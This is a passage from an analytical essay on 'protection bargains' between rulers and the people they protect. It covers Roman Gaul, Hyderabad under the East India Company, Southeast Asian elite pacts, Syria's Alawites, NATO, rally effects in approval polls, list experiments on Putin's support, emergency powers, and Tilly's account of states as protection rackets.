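Tacitus composed the speech himself, about forty years later. Marie Roux, in the commentary *Tacitus Histories IV.73-74*, thinks it reflects arguments that were common in Tacitus's own day. He could write either side, since in an earlier book he had a British chief call the Romans the thieves of the world. Roux also points out weaknesses in the speech. Cerialis promises equal rights to "conquerors and conquered", although Italians did not pay the provincial tribute. He tells the Gauls that they often command legions and govern provinces, which some scholars think is an exaggeration because the only Gaul they can find governing a Gallic province under Nero is Julius Vindex, who rebelled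 in 68. He also addresses only Gauls who held Roman citizenship, a small and privileged group.

The speech is therefore good evidence of how educated Romans justified the empire, but not of what Gauls believed. Their behaviour is more informative. The envoys at Reims did choose Rome, though with an army approaching. Rome had also taken conscripts from the Gauls as well as tribute. Tacitus reports that Cerialis sent these conscripts home, announcing that the legions needed no help, and that people paid the tribute more willingly once they had their young men back.

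The Gauls could hardly leave. Cerialis's soldiers wanted to burn Trier, and only his order stopped them. The bargain changed when Rome stopped protecting Gaul. In 260, with the Persians holding one emperor prisoner and Germans raiding across the Rhine, the Rhine army proclaimed its own commander, Postumus, as emperor. Gaul obeyed him and his successors until Aurelian recovered it in 274. The Gauls seem to have cared more about having the Rhine defended than about being ruled from Rome. Roman power in Gaul ended in the fifth century, and the kingdoms that replaced it fought one another, much as Cerialis had predicted. By then the Gauls had relied on Roman armies for four centuries, which had helped to make them defenceless.

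### Hyderabad and the East India Company

The Nizam of Hyderabad, who ruled a large state in south-central India, feared two neighbours: the Marathas, a confederacy under a minister called the Peshwa, and Tipu Sultan of Mysore. In March 1795 the Marathas beat him at Kharda. He gave up territory and agreed to pay 31 million rupees, a sum recorded in Hastings Fraser's *Our Faithful Ally, the Nizam* (1865). The British East India Company, his ally in an earlier war against Mysore, had stayed neutral, and the Nizam came to rely more on a corps of his own troops under French officers.

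The Company's new governor-general, Lord Wellesley, wanted those officers gone because Britain was at war with France. On 1 September 1798 the Nizam signed a treaty under which the Company would permanently keep about 6,000 troops in his territory. He would pay 2,417,100 rupees a year for them, according to Telangana360's *Hyderabad Treaty of Subsidiary Alliance* (2026). The money he had promised the Marathas would have paid for the troops for nearly thirteen years, so the price must have looked reasonable.

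The other terms harmed him more in the end. He had to dismiss the French and could employ no other Europeans without the Company's consent. He had to tell the Company about any correspondence with the Marathas on important matters and accept its ruling in any dispute with them. In return, the troops would protect him and his heirs and put down rebels, though they would not collect his taxes.

Mysore fell in May 1799, and the Nizam received a share of its territory that the partition treaty valued at about 1.8 million rupees a year. He kept it for less than sixteen months. The manuscript essay *The Marquess Wellesley K.G. in India* explains that the Marathas were encouraging his subjects to resist paying tribute and might invade, and that the existing force of 6,000 men could not stop an invasion. In October 1800 he agreed to a larger force of 10,000. To pay for it, he gave the Company the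 land he had helped it conquer from Mysore, including both his 1799 share and what he had gained in an earlier settlement of 1792.

By 1818 the Company had also destroyed Maratha power, so both of the enemies the Nizam had feared in 1798 were gone, but his payments grew. He was soon paying for another British-officered force, which a treaty of 1853 established as the Hyderabad Contingent, with at least 5,000 infantry, 2,000 cavalry and four batteries of artillery. The force put him in debt to the British, and he had to assign them the revenues of Berar, a rich cotton region. Fraser writes that the debt was mostly interest on British advances for a force that had stayed on a war footing for years. He also writes that the British spent a quarter of the assigned districts' revenue on running them, although the original understanding allowed an eighth. The next governor-general, Lord Canning,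 accepted this as a reason to write off the debt, and Aitchison's *A Collection of Treaties, Engagements and Sanads* records the cancellation of five million rupees.

Fraser pleads for gratitude to the Nizam in his book, and his father had been the Company's representative in Hyderabad. Even so, as a British officer he had little to gain by falsely claiming that the British had overcharged, and Canning's decision supports his account.

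The Nizam had no practical way out. The Company's troops were stationed near his capital, and when his official Mahipat Ram tried to build closer relations with the Marathas, he lost his post and eventually left the state. In an apparent sign of resentment, the Nizam's officers refused to let the British wounded into two of his forts after the battle of Assaye in 1803, in which the Company fought the Marathas partly on the Nizam's behalf. An article added to the treaty the next year obliged each side to admit the other's troops.

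The Nizam's payments did benefit his dynasty, which ruled for another century and a half, while Tipu Sultan died defending his capital and the Peshwa lost his throne. But it was the Company that defeated both of those rulers. By 1818 the army most able to depose the Nizam was the one he was paying for, and the arrangement had become somewhat like a protection racket. The farmers whose taxes funded it had no part in choosing it. Telangana360 attributes their poverty partly to other causes, including local landholders and bad administration.

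The bargain ended in 1947, when Britain left India and its authority over the princely states lapsed. The Nizam of Hyderabad tried to stay independent of the new Indian government, but India invaded on 13 September 1948, and his forces surrendered four days later.

### Frightened elites in Southeast Asia

The Nizam and the Gauls feared foreign armies as well as their neighbours. The political scientist Dan Slater studied a purely domestic version of the bargain in *Ordering Power* (2010). He asked why some dictatorships in Southeast Asia built strong states and lasted, while others were weak or fell. He concluded that the lasting ones began as "protection pacts", broad coalitions of elites who wanted a stronger state and tighter controls because they feared mass unrest.

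The elites are business owners, senior officials, the middle class and religious or nationalist leaders. They normally compete with one another and dislike paying taxes. Slater argues that they will put this aside only when they fear a particular kind of unrest. It has to reach the cities, where elites live, and involve demands for redistribution. Elites are more likely to unite if it also inflames ethnic or religious tension. It has to seem permanent, so that elites expect more of it if the government relaxes its control. It also has to start before the dictatorship does, or elites will blame the dictator for it.

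He compared Burma, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, South Vietnam and Thailand. All seven had unrest after the Second World War, so the mere presence of unrest cannot explain why they turned out differently.

Malaysia fits the argument best. Communists began a long insurgency there in 1948, when the country was already divided between Malays and Chinese. In May 1969, after an election in which the opposition did well, riots between the two groups killed about 200 people in Kuala Lumpur by the official count. The government suspended parliament until 1971, and when elections resumed, a broad coalition led by the main Malay party kept control. Elites accepted higher taxes, compulsory savings and limits on what they could say. In Singapore, strikes, leftist organising and ethnic riots in the 1950s and 1960s had a similar effect.

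The Philippines is the main contrast. Its communist-led Huk rebellion was mostly confined to the countryside in one part of Luzon, and the army had defeated it by the mid-1950s. When Ferdinand Marcos declared martial law in 1972, he too warned of communists, but most of the elite did not think they needed his protection. He had to buy their support with contracts and monopolies, and could tax them only lightly. The money ran short in the 1980s. Business leaders and the Catholic Church increasingly turned against him from 1983, and part of the army deserted him in February 1986. Slater groups Thailand and South Vietnam with the Philippines. He argues that regional rebellions in Burma and Indonesia produced a strong army instead of a broad civilian coalition, and that soldiers dominated the governments that followed.

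These cases help distinguish two kinds of support that the politics-of-fear model combines. Frightened elites will pay a government to protect them. Other elites support a government only because it pays them, and they withdraw that support when the payments stop.

Levitsky and Way (2011) admitted that it was not easy to write a critical review of Slater's *Ordering Power*, and Swamy called it a pioneering comparison in another review. Its argument still calls for caution because fear is hard to measure separately from its supposed results. If a historian decides that Malaysian elites must have been terrified because they accepted higher taxes, the explanation is circular. Slater tries to avoid this by using evidence of what elites thought at the time, but a scholar can always choose such evidence selectively.

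The comparison covers only seven countries, so other differences between them could also explain the results. Britain governed both of the strongest cases, Malaysia and Singapore, and built up the colonial state to fight the communists. Slater can reply that Britain governed Burma too, and that the fight against the communists was a response to unrest. Levitsky and Way give more weight to Western pressure in their own work on authoritarian regimes. That pressure also mattered in Manila, where the United States urged Marcos to leave and flew him out. But his domestic supporters had been abandoning him for some time, so American pressure probably explains when he fell better than it explains why he was weak.

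The word "protection" can also mislead here, because these elites feared both violence and the loss of their property and privileges to poorer people. The pact harmed workers who were not party to it, because the government broke up their unions.

Malaysia's coalition lost a national election for the first time in 2018, after prosecutors in several countries had accused people close to the prime minister of stealing billions from a state investment fund. Almost fifty years had passed since the riots, and many voters had no memory of them. *R* had plausibly fallen while *P* rose, though a single election cannot show which mattered more.

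### Minorities under the Assads

Hafez al-Assad, an air force officer from Syria's Alawite minority, took power in 1970, and his son Bashar succeeded him in 2000. Alawites make up about a tenth of the mostly Sunni country, and many Sunni clerics have treated their branch of Islam as heresy. The Assads put Alawites in charge of the best army units and the security services. Christians, Druze and other minorities had less power, but many also preferred a secular dictator to an Islamist government.

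They had some cause for this. In 1979 gunmen at an artillery school in Aleppo picked out Alawite cadets and killed dozens of them. The regime killed far more people in suppressing the Islamist revolt of those years. In 1982 it destroyed much of the city of Hama, where estimates of the dead run from 10,000 to 40,000. After that, Alawites had reason to fear revenge as well as prejudice.

No one knows how many Alawites supported the regime, because no one could conduct an honest survey. Most Alawites were not rich, and tens of thousands of Alawite men died fighting for Bashar al-Assad in the civil war that began in 2011. Dissent was dangerous even for members of the ruler's own group. The Alawite economist Aref Dalila, for example, spent seven years in prison for calling for reform. Some Alawites could emigrate, but the group as a whole could not get out of the bargain, because Sunni opponents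 would still associate them with the regime.

The regime fell in December 2024, less than two weeks after rebels led by an Islamist group began advancing from the north-west. Most of the army, including many of its Alawite soldiers, went home instead of fighting. The soldiers almost certainly still feared the rebels, but they had apparently concluded that the regime could no longer protect anyone and was not worth dying for. Hobbes would have said that they no longer had a duty to the regime because it could not protect them.

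Three months later many of their fears came true. On 6 March 2025 fighters loyal to the old regime attacked the new government's forces, setting off further clashes and days of killing (UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria). About 1,400 people died, most of them civilians, and attackers reportedly singled out Alawite men before killing them (UN News, 2025). An inquiry by the Syrian authorities listed 1,426 dead (*UN commission finds violence against Syria Alawites likely included 'war crimes'*). The UN investigators found that members of the new government's forces and fighters linked to the old regime had likely committed war crimes (BBC, *War crimes likely committed in Syria coastal violence, UN says*). They found that some factions on the government's side had carried out "widespread and systematic" violence, but found no evidence that Damascus had ordered it (The New Arab, *Syria factions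 committed 'widespread, systematic' attacks on civilians in coastal region*).

I think these killings both vindicate the old fear and show that the regime had fed it. The fear was right as a prediction, since armed men did kill Alawites for being Alawites, and a new government that had promised to protect minorities failed to do so. Further violence in the Druze-majority province of Sweida later in 2025 suggests that the danger extended beyond the Assads' own sect.

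But the regime had partly created the danger Alawites faced in 2025. For decades it had used Alawite units to shell and imprison Sunnis, which gave victims a reason to hate the whole community. Critics add that it released Islamist prisoners in 2011. Samuel Doe's regime had left the Krahn of Liberia in much the same position. Men loyal to Assad also set off the violence in March. The UN investigation established who did the killing, but it could not establish how Syrians would have treated Alawites if the Assads had never ruled, or if Bashar had gone in 2011. The massacres therefore show that *R* was high by 2025, but not that it was high to begin with.

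The killings of Alawites on the coast in March 2025 don't show that keeping Assad was the better choice. Many more Alawites died as his soldiers than died in those killings. A defender of the old bargain could argue that the soldiers prevented something worse, and nobody can rule that out. Still, it is bad to depend on a protector whose conduct makes the alternative steadily more dangerous, even if its subjects become more afraid of losing it every year.

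### Western Europe under American protection

After 1945, Western European governments feared the Soviet Union, and several feared Germany almost as much. They wanted American money and troops. In a 1986 article, the Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad called the result an "empire by invitation". He argued that the United States gained enormous influence over Western Europe largely because Europeans asked it to come and pressed it to stay. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, worked hard for the alliance that became NATO in 1949.

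Governments invited American protection, but not all of their citizens agreed. Communist parties won about a quarter of the vote in France and more in Italy, and American agents secretly funded their opponents. The United States also pressured its clients when they acted on their own. In 1956 it threatened the British currency until Britain gave up its invasion of Egypt.

Yet America demanded less of its allies than empires usually demanded of their subjects. It usually spent a larger share of its income on defence than its allies did. Europeans provided bases, followed the American lead on many questions and bought American weapons. West Germany agreed in the 1960s to buy enough of them to offset the foreign-exchange cost of American troops on its soil. American protection also made Europeans less afraid of one another. France could tolerate a rearmed West Germany in 1955 because American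 soldiers were stationed there and West German forces served under NATO command.

America's allies could also leave. In 1966 Charles de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command and told American forces to leave the country. They were gone within about a year, and France remained a member of the alliance. When Hungary announced in 1956 that it was leaving the Soviet Union's alliance, the Soviets sent in tanks and overthrew its government.

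The terms of American protection in Europe have changed since 2025. Donald Trump began his second term by demanding that Europeans pay far more for defence. In January 2025 he refused to rule out using force to obtain Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally. That June, NATO's members set a target of spending 5 per cent of national income on defence and related needs by 2035, including 3.5 per cent on core military needs, though Spain said it would not need to spend that much. In July the European Union accepted a 15 per cent American tariff on most of its exports, and its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, defended the deal partly by citing security and Ukraine.

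In 2026 the United States began to withdraw some of its protection. In June it told allies that it would contribute less to NATO's plans for rapid reinforcement, complaining of an "unhealthy codependency" on American troops, according to The News International's *US cuts NATO force role* (2026). Two weeks later the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, rebuked the allies in Brussels and opened a six-month review of American forces in Europe, according to the Associated Press' *Hegseth's Brussels broadside* (2026). About 80,000 American troops remained there in August, compared with roughly 300,000 in the 1980s. Cook (2026), in *US defense review presses NATO allies*, reported that further cuts would depend on how well Europe and Canada took over the continent's conventional defence. The United States would then provide backup, including with nuclear weapons.

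These demands differ from those of an ordinary exploitative protector. Money that Germany spends on its own army is not rent, because Germany keeps the army and becomes less dependent on its protector. A tariff, or pressure to buy American weapons, is closer to rent. The United States is charging its allies more, as the Nizam's protector did, but it is also pressing them to arm themselves, whereas the Nizam was disarmed.

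The two aims conflict. Suppose an ally thinks American protection is worth 10 if it is certain to come. If threats to leave reduce the ally's confidence to 60 per cent, the protection is worth only 6, and the ally will pay less for it and spend more on alternatives. Europeans have promised higher spending and accepted the tariff, but they have also invested in alternatives. Germany loosened its constitutional debt limit to rearm, and the European Union created a 150-billion-euro defence loan fund that generally limits parts from outside Europe and its close partners to 35 per cent of a product's cost. A RAND study found that a fast, uncoordinated American withdrawal could push important allies further away from American weapons (reported in Scanlon, 2026, *Hasty US exit from Europe could drive allies away from American arms*).

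None of this has ended the bargain yet. Europe still relies on the United States for much of its intelligence, air transport and nuclear deterrence, and replacing these will take years. During that time the United States can demand more in return for protection than it will be able to later.

### When the price stays low

The size of the danger is a poor guide to how much a protector demands. The United States still demanded little of Europe in return for protection after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, but the Nizam's protector demanded more of him after Mysore and the Marathas fell. A smaller *R* should have strengthened the position of both Europe and the Nizam, but by then the Nizam could no longer take advantage of it because *C*, the difficulty of getting rid of his protector, had become too great.

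The possibility of leaving seems to matter more. Western European states kept their own armies, and two of them built nuclear weapons. France showed that a member could send American troops home without suffering for it. For most of the Cold War the United States also had a competitor, and treating its allies badly might have pushed some of them towards neutrality. The Nizam also had an alternative to the British until he dismissed his French officers.

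Rome is a partial exception, since the Gauls could not leave but the terms improved for many of them. Gallic nobles entered the Senate from AD 48, and in 212 the emperor Caracalla gave citizenship to nearly all free people in the empire, though he may have wanted more taxpayers. Sharing rights and offices can limit what a protector demands of subjects who cannot leave, but Rome took more than two and a half centuries to share them this widely.

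How much people give up for protection also depends on whether the protector eases or worsens their fear of one another. The French could risk quarreling with Washington because American troops had made them less afraid of Germans. In Syria, the Assads made Alawites more afraid of Sunnis, and Alawite families kept losing sons in the regime's defense until it was visibly beaten.

Five cases chosen because historians know them well can't prove any of this. Western Europe differs from the others in several ways. Its protector and most of the protected states were rich and democratic, and any of these differences might have kept the protector's demands low even if those states had been unable to leave. The Hyderabad case is more helpful because the same ruler and protector renegotiated several times. In August 1798 the Nizam still had a French-officered corps of about 14,000 men, more than twice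 the force the Company was offering him. By the end of October the Company's troops had surrounded and disarmed the corps, and he negotiated every later treaty on his defence without it.

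## How much support an outside threat buys, and for how long

Historians have to guess what the Gauls thought of Rome from how the Gauls acted, because there were no polls. Support for modern leaders is easier to study. Gallup has asked Americans since the 1930s whether they approve of the way the president is doing his job, and pollsters elsewhere ask much the same question. Their figures show how a leader's support changes in the weeks after a danger appears and how long the change lasts.

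Presidents usually lose popularity over time, but the political scientist John Mueller noticed that certain events interrupt the decline. The jump in approval that follows such an event is called the rally effect. His paper *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson* (1970) defines these events as international, directly involving the United States and particularly the president, and "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused".

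The largest rally on record followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Anatomy of a Rally Effect* (Hetherington and Nelson, 2003) gives George W. Bush's approval as 51 per cent on 10 September, 86 per cent on 15 September and 90 per cent a week later. Most of the new support came from people outside his party. Among Democrats, his approval rose from 28 per cent in August to 84 per cent on 21 September. His overall rating took nearly six months to fall to 80 per cent. In November 2002 it was still 68 per cent, after losing a little over half of what it had gained.

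Gallup (2001) published a list of all 16 rallies of ten points or more since 1941, including these:

| Event | Approval before (%) | Approval after (%) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | 72 | 84 | 30 weeks |
| Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 | 61 | 74 | 31 weeks |
| Halt to bombing of North Vietnam, 1968 | 36 | 50 | 19 weeks |
| Vietnam peace agreement, 1973 | 51 | 67 | 15 weeks |
| Iran hostage crisis, 1979 | 38 | 51 | 16 weeks |
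| Gulf War begins, 1991 | 64 | 82 | 41 weeks |
| Terrorist attacks, 2001 | 51 | 86 | not yet known |

Seven of the 16 rallies followed a step towards peace, which is hard to explain if every rally comes from fear. A truce makes the outside world look safer, so people should need a protector less. But it also lowers the harm they expect under their current protector, which may be why they reward him. Whatever the reason, a jump in approval is weak evidence that people are frightened.

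### Patriotism or silence

One explanation for rallies is that people in danger identify more strongly with their country, and the president is its most visible symbol. Richard Brody, a political scientist, doubted this because similar events had opposite effects. Lyndon Johnson's approval fell after North Korea seized an American ship, the *Pueblo*, in 1968, but Gerald Ford's rose by 11 points after Cambodia seized another, the *Mayaguez*, in 1975.

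*The "Rally-'Round-the-Flag" Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force* (Murray 2017) describes Brody's view that the difference lay in what the public heard. In his account, the president has nearly all the information at the start of a crisis, so opposition politicians avoid risk by keeping quiet or offering vague support. Reporters mostly relay arguments among officials, and now they have no criticism to report. The public hears only the president's side and concludes that he must be doing well.

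Hetherington and Nelson reply that Ford sent Marines to rescue his ship while Johnson left his in North Korean hands, and that this difference could well have affected how patriotic Americans responded. They also suspect that the opposition keeps quiet because it can see the public rallying. When the Republican candidate John Connally criticised Jimmy Carter the day after Iranians seized the American embassy in 1979, the response was so hostile that Connally reversed himself and called on everyone to rally behind the president. Hetherington and Nelson conclude that patriotism explains why rallies start, and that the behaviour of opposition leaders explains much of how long they last.

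That division seems fair for the biggest rallies, but patriotic feeling doesn't always help whoever is in office. Balcells, Tellez and Villamil (2023) found that Russia's invasion of Ukraine strengthened national identification among Spaniards, even in Catalonia and the Basque Country, but did not improve their opinion of Spain's political leaders.

Neither explanation quite matches the protection bargain. People who rally out of patriotism aren't necessarily comparing the ruler with anything. If they rally because the critics have gone quiet, they have come to think better of the ruler. This lowers *P*, the harm they expect under him, but doesn't change *R*, the harm they expect from rivals without him.

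### Most threats buy very little

Early researchers mostly studied dramatic, well-remembered episodes and put the typical rally in approval at 5 to 7 points. Later researchers started from complete lists of disputes and found much smaller rallies. According to Murray, Brad Lian and John Oneal looked at every major American deployment short of combat from 1950 to 1984 and found an average change in approval of zero. Oneal and a different co-author found an average of 1.4 points across 41 crises.

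Baker and Oneal (2001), in *Patriotism or Opinion Leadership?*, examined all 193 military disputes involving the United States between 1933 and 1992. The rallies that followed uses of force were too small to distinguish from chance. Disputes during a crisis, when the country was not already at war, raised presidential approval by about 3.5 points on average. They thought a president could not expect more than 5 points even in the most favourable circumstances. Only full-scale wars, which were 2 per cent of the cases, consistently produced sizeable rallies.

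Many of the 193 disputes were minor, and people are unlikely to feel grateful for protection from a danger they have barely heard of. Rallies were larger when the *New York Times* gave the dispute a prominent headline. Leaders outside the United States fared worse. In *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys*, Seo and Horiuchi (2022) examined 46 military disputes and the approval of leaders in 27 countries. They found that the disputes reduced approval on average, so starting one is unlikely to make a leader more popular.

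The war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026 was widely covered but produced no rally in support for Donald Trump. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) puts his average approval at 41 per cent just before the attack and 39 per cent on 7 April. An AP-NORC poll in July put it at 33 per cent (St. George, 2026, *New poll shows two-thirds of Americans say war with Iran has not*). Other unpopular policies, including tariffs, also affected these ratings. Support for the war itself is a cleaner measure, and it didn't rise either. Marist Poll (2026) found 44 per cent in favour of military action in the first week, about the same as in January.

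In a Fox News poll that Ramsay and Gallagher cite, 61 per cent of Americans called Iran a real threat to national security. But most respondents to a Quinnipiac poll said the threat had not been imminent, and 54 per cent in a CNN poll said military action would make Iran more of a threat. A high *R* adds little support for a protector whose own actions seem to be raising the danger.

The opposition stayed vocal this time. *The myth of rally round the flag* (Cassier, 2026) reports a May poll in which 90 per cent of Democrats disapproved of Trump's handling of the Iran war and 73 per cent of Republicans supported it. A Georgetown University analysis, *Does U.S. Public Opinion Support President Trump on the War in Iran?*, notes that the administration skipped the months of public persuasion that came before the wars of 1991 and 2003. Both theories of the rally can therefore explain why none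 occurred, so this war alone can't show which theory is right.

### Putin's longer rallies

Vladimir Putin has gained more support from foreign conflict than most American presidents have. The main figures come from the Levada Center, an independent pollster that the Russian government has labelled a foreign agent. His approval rose from 69 to 83 per cent when Russia seized Crimea in 2014, according to Deseret News. It peaked at 86 per cent and had fallen to 70 by September 2018, after the government proposed changes to pensions, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2018). The full-scale invasion of Ukraine raised it from 71 per cent in February 2022 to 83 per cent in March, Russia Matters reported.

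The second rally has lasted far longer than Bush's. *Putin ends 2025 with high approval ratings* (Aris, 2026) put his approval at 85 per cent at the end of that year. His rating then slid, and in June 2026 it dropped five points to 74 per cent. *Putin's approval slides 5 percentage points in one month* (NV, 2026) called this the steepest fall since September 2022, when he began calling up reservists. *Рейтинги ноября 2026 года* (Levada Center, 2026) describes a modest recovery in Russians' view of the authorities since the summer.

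Levada's director, Denis Volkov, has described what many Russians believe: "Putin defends us, otherwise we would be eaten alive." The two steep falls fit this bargain of support for protection. After the call-up, Russians had to give more in return for protection. In the summer of 2026 the protection itself looked worse, as Russians dealt with drone attacks and trouble getting petrol, which Levada links to the darker public mood.

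Brody's theory offers another reason for the long plateau, which is that Russian opposition leaders can't start criticising again after a few months, as American ones do. The Russian state made it a crime to spread what it calls fakes about the army, and it detained thousands of protesters. But people who are afraid to criticise the war in public may also be afraid to criticise it to a pollster.

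Volkov told the Carnegie Endowment that Levada's response rate has returned to its normal level of about 30 per cent. This is some evidence that people haven't become more reluctant to take part, but it is little help in judging whether those who take part are honest.

### Asking without asking

A list experiment gets round the problem by estimating support for Putin without asking anyone to reveal their own opinion of him. Researchers randomly split respondents into two groups. Each person in the first group sees a list of, say, Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin, and says how many of them they support, but not which ones. The second group does the same with Putin added to the list. If the first group's average is 1.1 and the second's is 1.9, the difference of 0.8 implies that 80 per cent support Putin.

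The method has three weaknesses.

- It is imprecise. With 800 people in each group and typical variation in the answers, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, against about 2 for a direct question to all 1,600.
- It does not hide everyone. A person who supports nobody on the longer list has to answer "none", which gives the game away, so a nervous opponent may say "one" instead.
- People tend to undercount when a list is longer, whoever the extra name is. This makes Putin look less popular than he is.

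Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach and two colleagues ran list experiments in Russia in early 2015, at the height of the Crimea rally, and published them as *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017). In a list experiment, respondents say how many of the people on a list they support, but not which ones. Putin's approval was 86 to 88 per cent when respondents were asked directly and about 80 per cent when estimated from the lists. Tests with other names suggested that part of the gap arose because the list method undercounts support. The researchers concluded that the ratings were largely genuine.

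When the same team repeated the exercise in the early 2020s, the gap was wider. But the signs of undercounting were also stronger, and the team warned that the method could not show how much of the gap was due to fear. In April 2022, Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub asked an online sample about the invasion itself. When asked directly, 68 per cent said they supported it, compared with 53 per cent in the list version. People who join online panels aren't typical Russians, so the 15-point gap is more informative than either level.

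People can hide their views without fearing the police. Henry Hale argued in 2022 that part of the rally behind Putin after the annexation of Crimea was a cascade, in which people claimed to support him because everyone around them seemed to. Hale combined a list experiment with a survey that had questioned the same Russians before and after the annexation.

Most Russians who told pollsters in 2015 that they supported Putin were probably telling the truth. The share who are lying is probably higher now, though nobody can say by how much. A list experiment can only detect lying. It cannot distinguish a Russian who admires Putin from one who fears what would come after him, or from one who has never heard a serious case for anybody else.

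### Trading liberty for safety

Approving of a leader requires no sacrifice, so a better test of the bargain is whether frightened people will give up something they value. For their 2004 paper *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, Darren Davis and Brian Silver surveyed about 1,400 Americans in the months after September 2001. About 45 per cent agreed that people would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. Respondents who felt more threatened were willing to give up more.

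People who distrusted the government were less willing to make the trade, however threatened they felt, and African Americans were less willing than white Americans. This makes sense if people consider what the protector will do with its new powers as well as what the enemy might do. A group that has had bad experiences with the police has reason to expect worse from the protector.

A survey can't show that the threat caused these attitudes, since anxious people may differ in other ways. In *Democracy at Risk* (2009), Jennifer Merolla and Elizabeth Zechmeister addressed this problem by showing some participants alarming news about terrorism and others good news. Those who saw the alarming news were generally more willing to restrict liberties and more drawn to strong leaders. These were short-term reactions to a news story. A real attack might have a larger effect, or it might make people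 angry with the government for failing to stop it.

Marc Hetherington and Elizabeth Suhay found in 2011 that threat had the most effect on people without authoritarian attitudes. People with those attitudes already favoured harsh measures. A protector who frightens the public therefore gains support mainly among people who would normally object.

For *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, Marcella Alsan and colleagues surveyed hundreds of thousands of people in 15 countries during the pandemic, starting in early 2020. Many were willing to give up rights for better public health, and those personally at risk were more willing. Information about the trade-off changed their answers. Their willingness declined over the first year and then levelled off, so the fear faded, but not completely.

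It is harder to tell whether fear of AI leads people to accept a central authority. In a survey that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019, 82 per cent of Americans agreed that AI and robots need careful management. But people can want careful management without wanting one authority in charge, and many who fear AI fear the companies and governments that would control it. To find out, researchers would have to tell some respondents, chosen at random, about a rival country's AI or a dangerous AI system, then ask all respondents whether they would accept a specific central body with specific powers. They would also have to ask again months later to see whether any effect lasts.

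### Powers that outlast the fear

After September 2001, the share of Americans who trusted the government to do what is right at least most of the time rose from 30 to 64 per cent. Hetherington and Nelson report that it had fallen to 49 per cent by December and was close to its old level by July 2002. Trust also varied by issue. In January 2002, 69 per cent trusted the government on national security and terrorism, but only 38 per cent did on matters like health care and the economy.

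Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance, within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks. It set 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006, long after trust had returned to normal, it made 14 of them permanent, and it kept extending the other two until they lapsed in 2020. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. It ended the emergency two years later, just after it had written versions of the powers to search homes and restrict people's movements into ordinary law.

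The economic historian Robert Higgs called this pattern a ratchet in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). Government expands in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not to its former size. One reason is that a majority frightened for only a few weeks can grant a power, but taking it back requires a second majority that cares enough to act. By then agencies rely on the power, and no politician wants to have repealed it just before the next attack. In the earlier comparison, a threat raises *R* for a while, but the powers granted in the meantime can raise *C*, the cost of getting rid of the protector, for much longer.

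Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to decline while under a state of emergency. The figure may exaggerate the effect of emergency powers, because serious crises can damage a democracy even when no emergency is declared, and leaders who already mean to weaken it have a motive to declare one.

Many emergency powers end. Most democracies dropped their pandemic stay-at-home orders within about two years, and people tend to forget the powers that lapsed. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards in September 1939 for the war against Germany, and the police were still asking for them in December 1950, when a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his. He lost in court, but the Lord Chief Justice criticized the use of a wartime law in peacetime. The government abolished the cards in February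 1952, almost seven years after Germany surrendered.

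## Invented and exaggerated threats

Britain introduced its identity cards because of a real war. A protector can also ask for money and powers to counter a danger that it has greatly exaggerated or made up.

The sociologist Charles Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, compared governments to gangsters who charge shopkeepers for protection. He defined a racketeer as someone who creates a danger and then charges for protection from it. A legitimate protector offers a needed defence against a danger it can do little to control, and ideally charges no more than its competitors. Tilly thought many governments are closer to racketeers, since they often "simulate, stimulate, or even fabricate" threats of war. He admitted that his essay had few illustrations and no real evidence, so it is more useful for judging whether a particular government is a racketeer than as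 evidence that many are.

Tilly (1982) wrote in *Warmaking and Statemaking as Organized Crime*, an earlier version of the essay, that people's view of protection depends mainly on "the reality and externality of the threat", that is, on whether the danger is real and whether the protector caused it.

| | The protector did not cause it | The protector caused it |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger is real** | Ordinary protection, such as Roman troops on the Rhine | A racket, such as provoking or sponsoring an enemy |
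| **The danger is imaginary or much smaller than claimed** | Threat inflation, such as the American case against Iraq in 2003 | A staged attack, such as those at Mukden and Gleiwitz |

An enemy that the protector sponsors is a separate problem, because people are right to fear it. Tilly also counted protection against imaginary threats as a racket. That definition is too broad, because it makes a government a racketeer even when it honestly misjudges an enemy.

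Tilly borrowed an example from the economic historian Frederic Lane. A prince can hold off his enemies and keep order for 50 million pounds, but he collects 75 million in taxes and keeps the other 25 million as rent. Exaggerating the enemy helps him hide the rent, because he can say that defence costs the full 75 million. Where officials own the government, as in a military junta, Lane expected them to keep costs high by paying themselves more, and to charge subjects well above those costs.

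### Why warnings are hard to check

Subjects know what they pay in tax but cannot see a foreign army's plans. The protector has the spies and decides which of their reports to publish. A private citizen who investigates a threat bears the whole burden, while everyone shares the benefit. If the protector raises an army and no attack follows, subjects still cannot tell whether the army deterred the enemy or there was never any danger.

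Suppose a grave threat exists in one year out of ten. The protector always warns of it, but also gives a warning in half of the safe years. Over 1,000 years it would give 100 true warnings and 450 false ones, so a warning is true in 100 cases out of 550, or about 18 per cent. In general,

$$P(\text{threat} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9f}$$

where $f$ is the share of safe years in which the protector warns anyway. If independent checks cut $f$ from 50 to 5 per cent, there would be only 45 false warnings, and a warning would be true about 69 per cent of the time.

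Now suppose an undefended country loses 100 if the threat is real, while protection costs 10 and always works. After a warning from the unchecked protector, the expected loss without protection is about 18, so subjects should pay the 10 even though they know that more than four in five warnings are false. People may therefore keep paying a protector they know is dishonest.

It still costs them a lot. Over the 1,000 years they pay 5,500, of which 4,500 is spent on false alarms. With independent checks they would pay 1,450, with 450 spent on false alarms. The checks would save them about 4 a year, so they should be willing to pay up to that much for them. A protector that keeps the money from false alarms would lose a similar amount if the checks were introduced.

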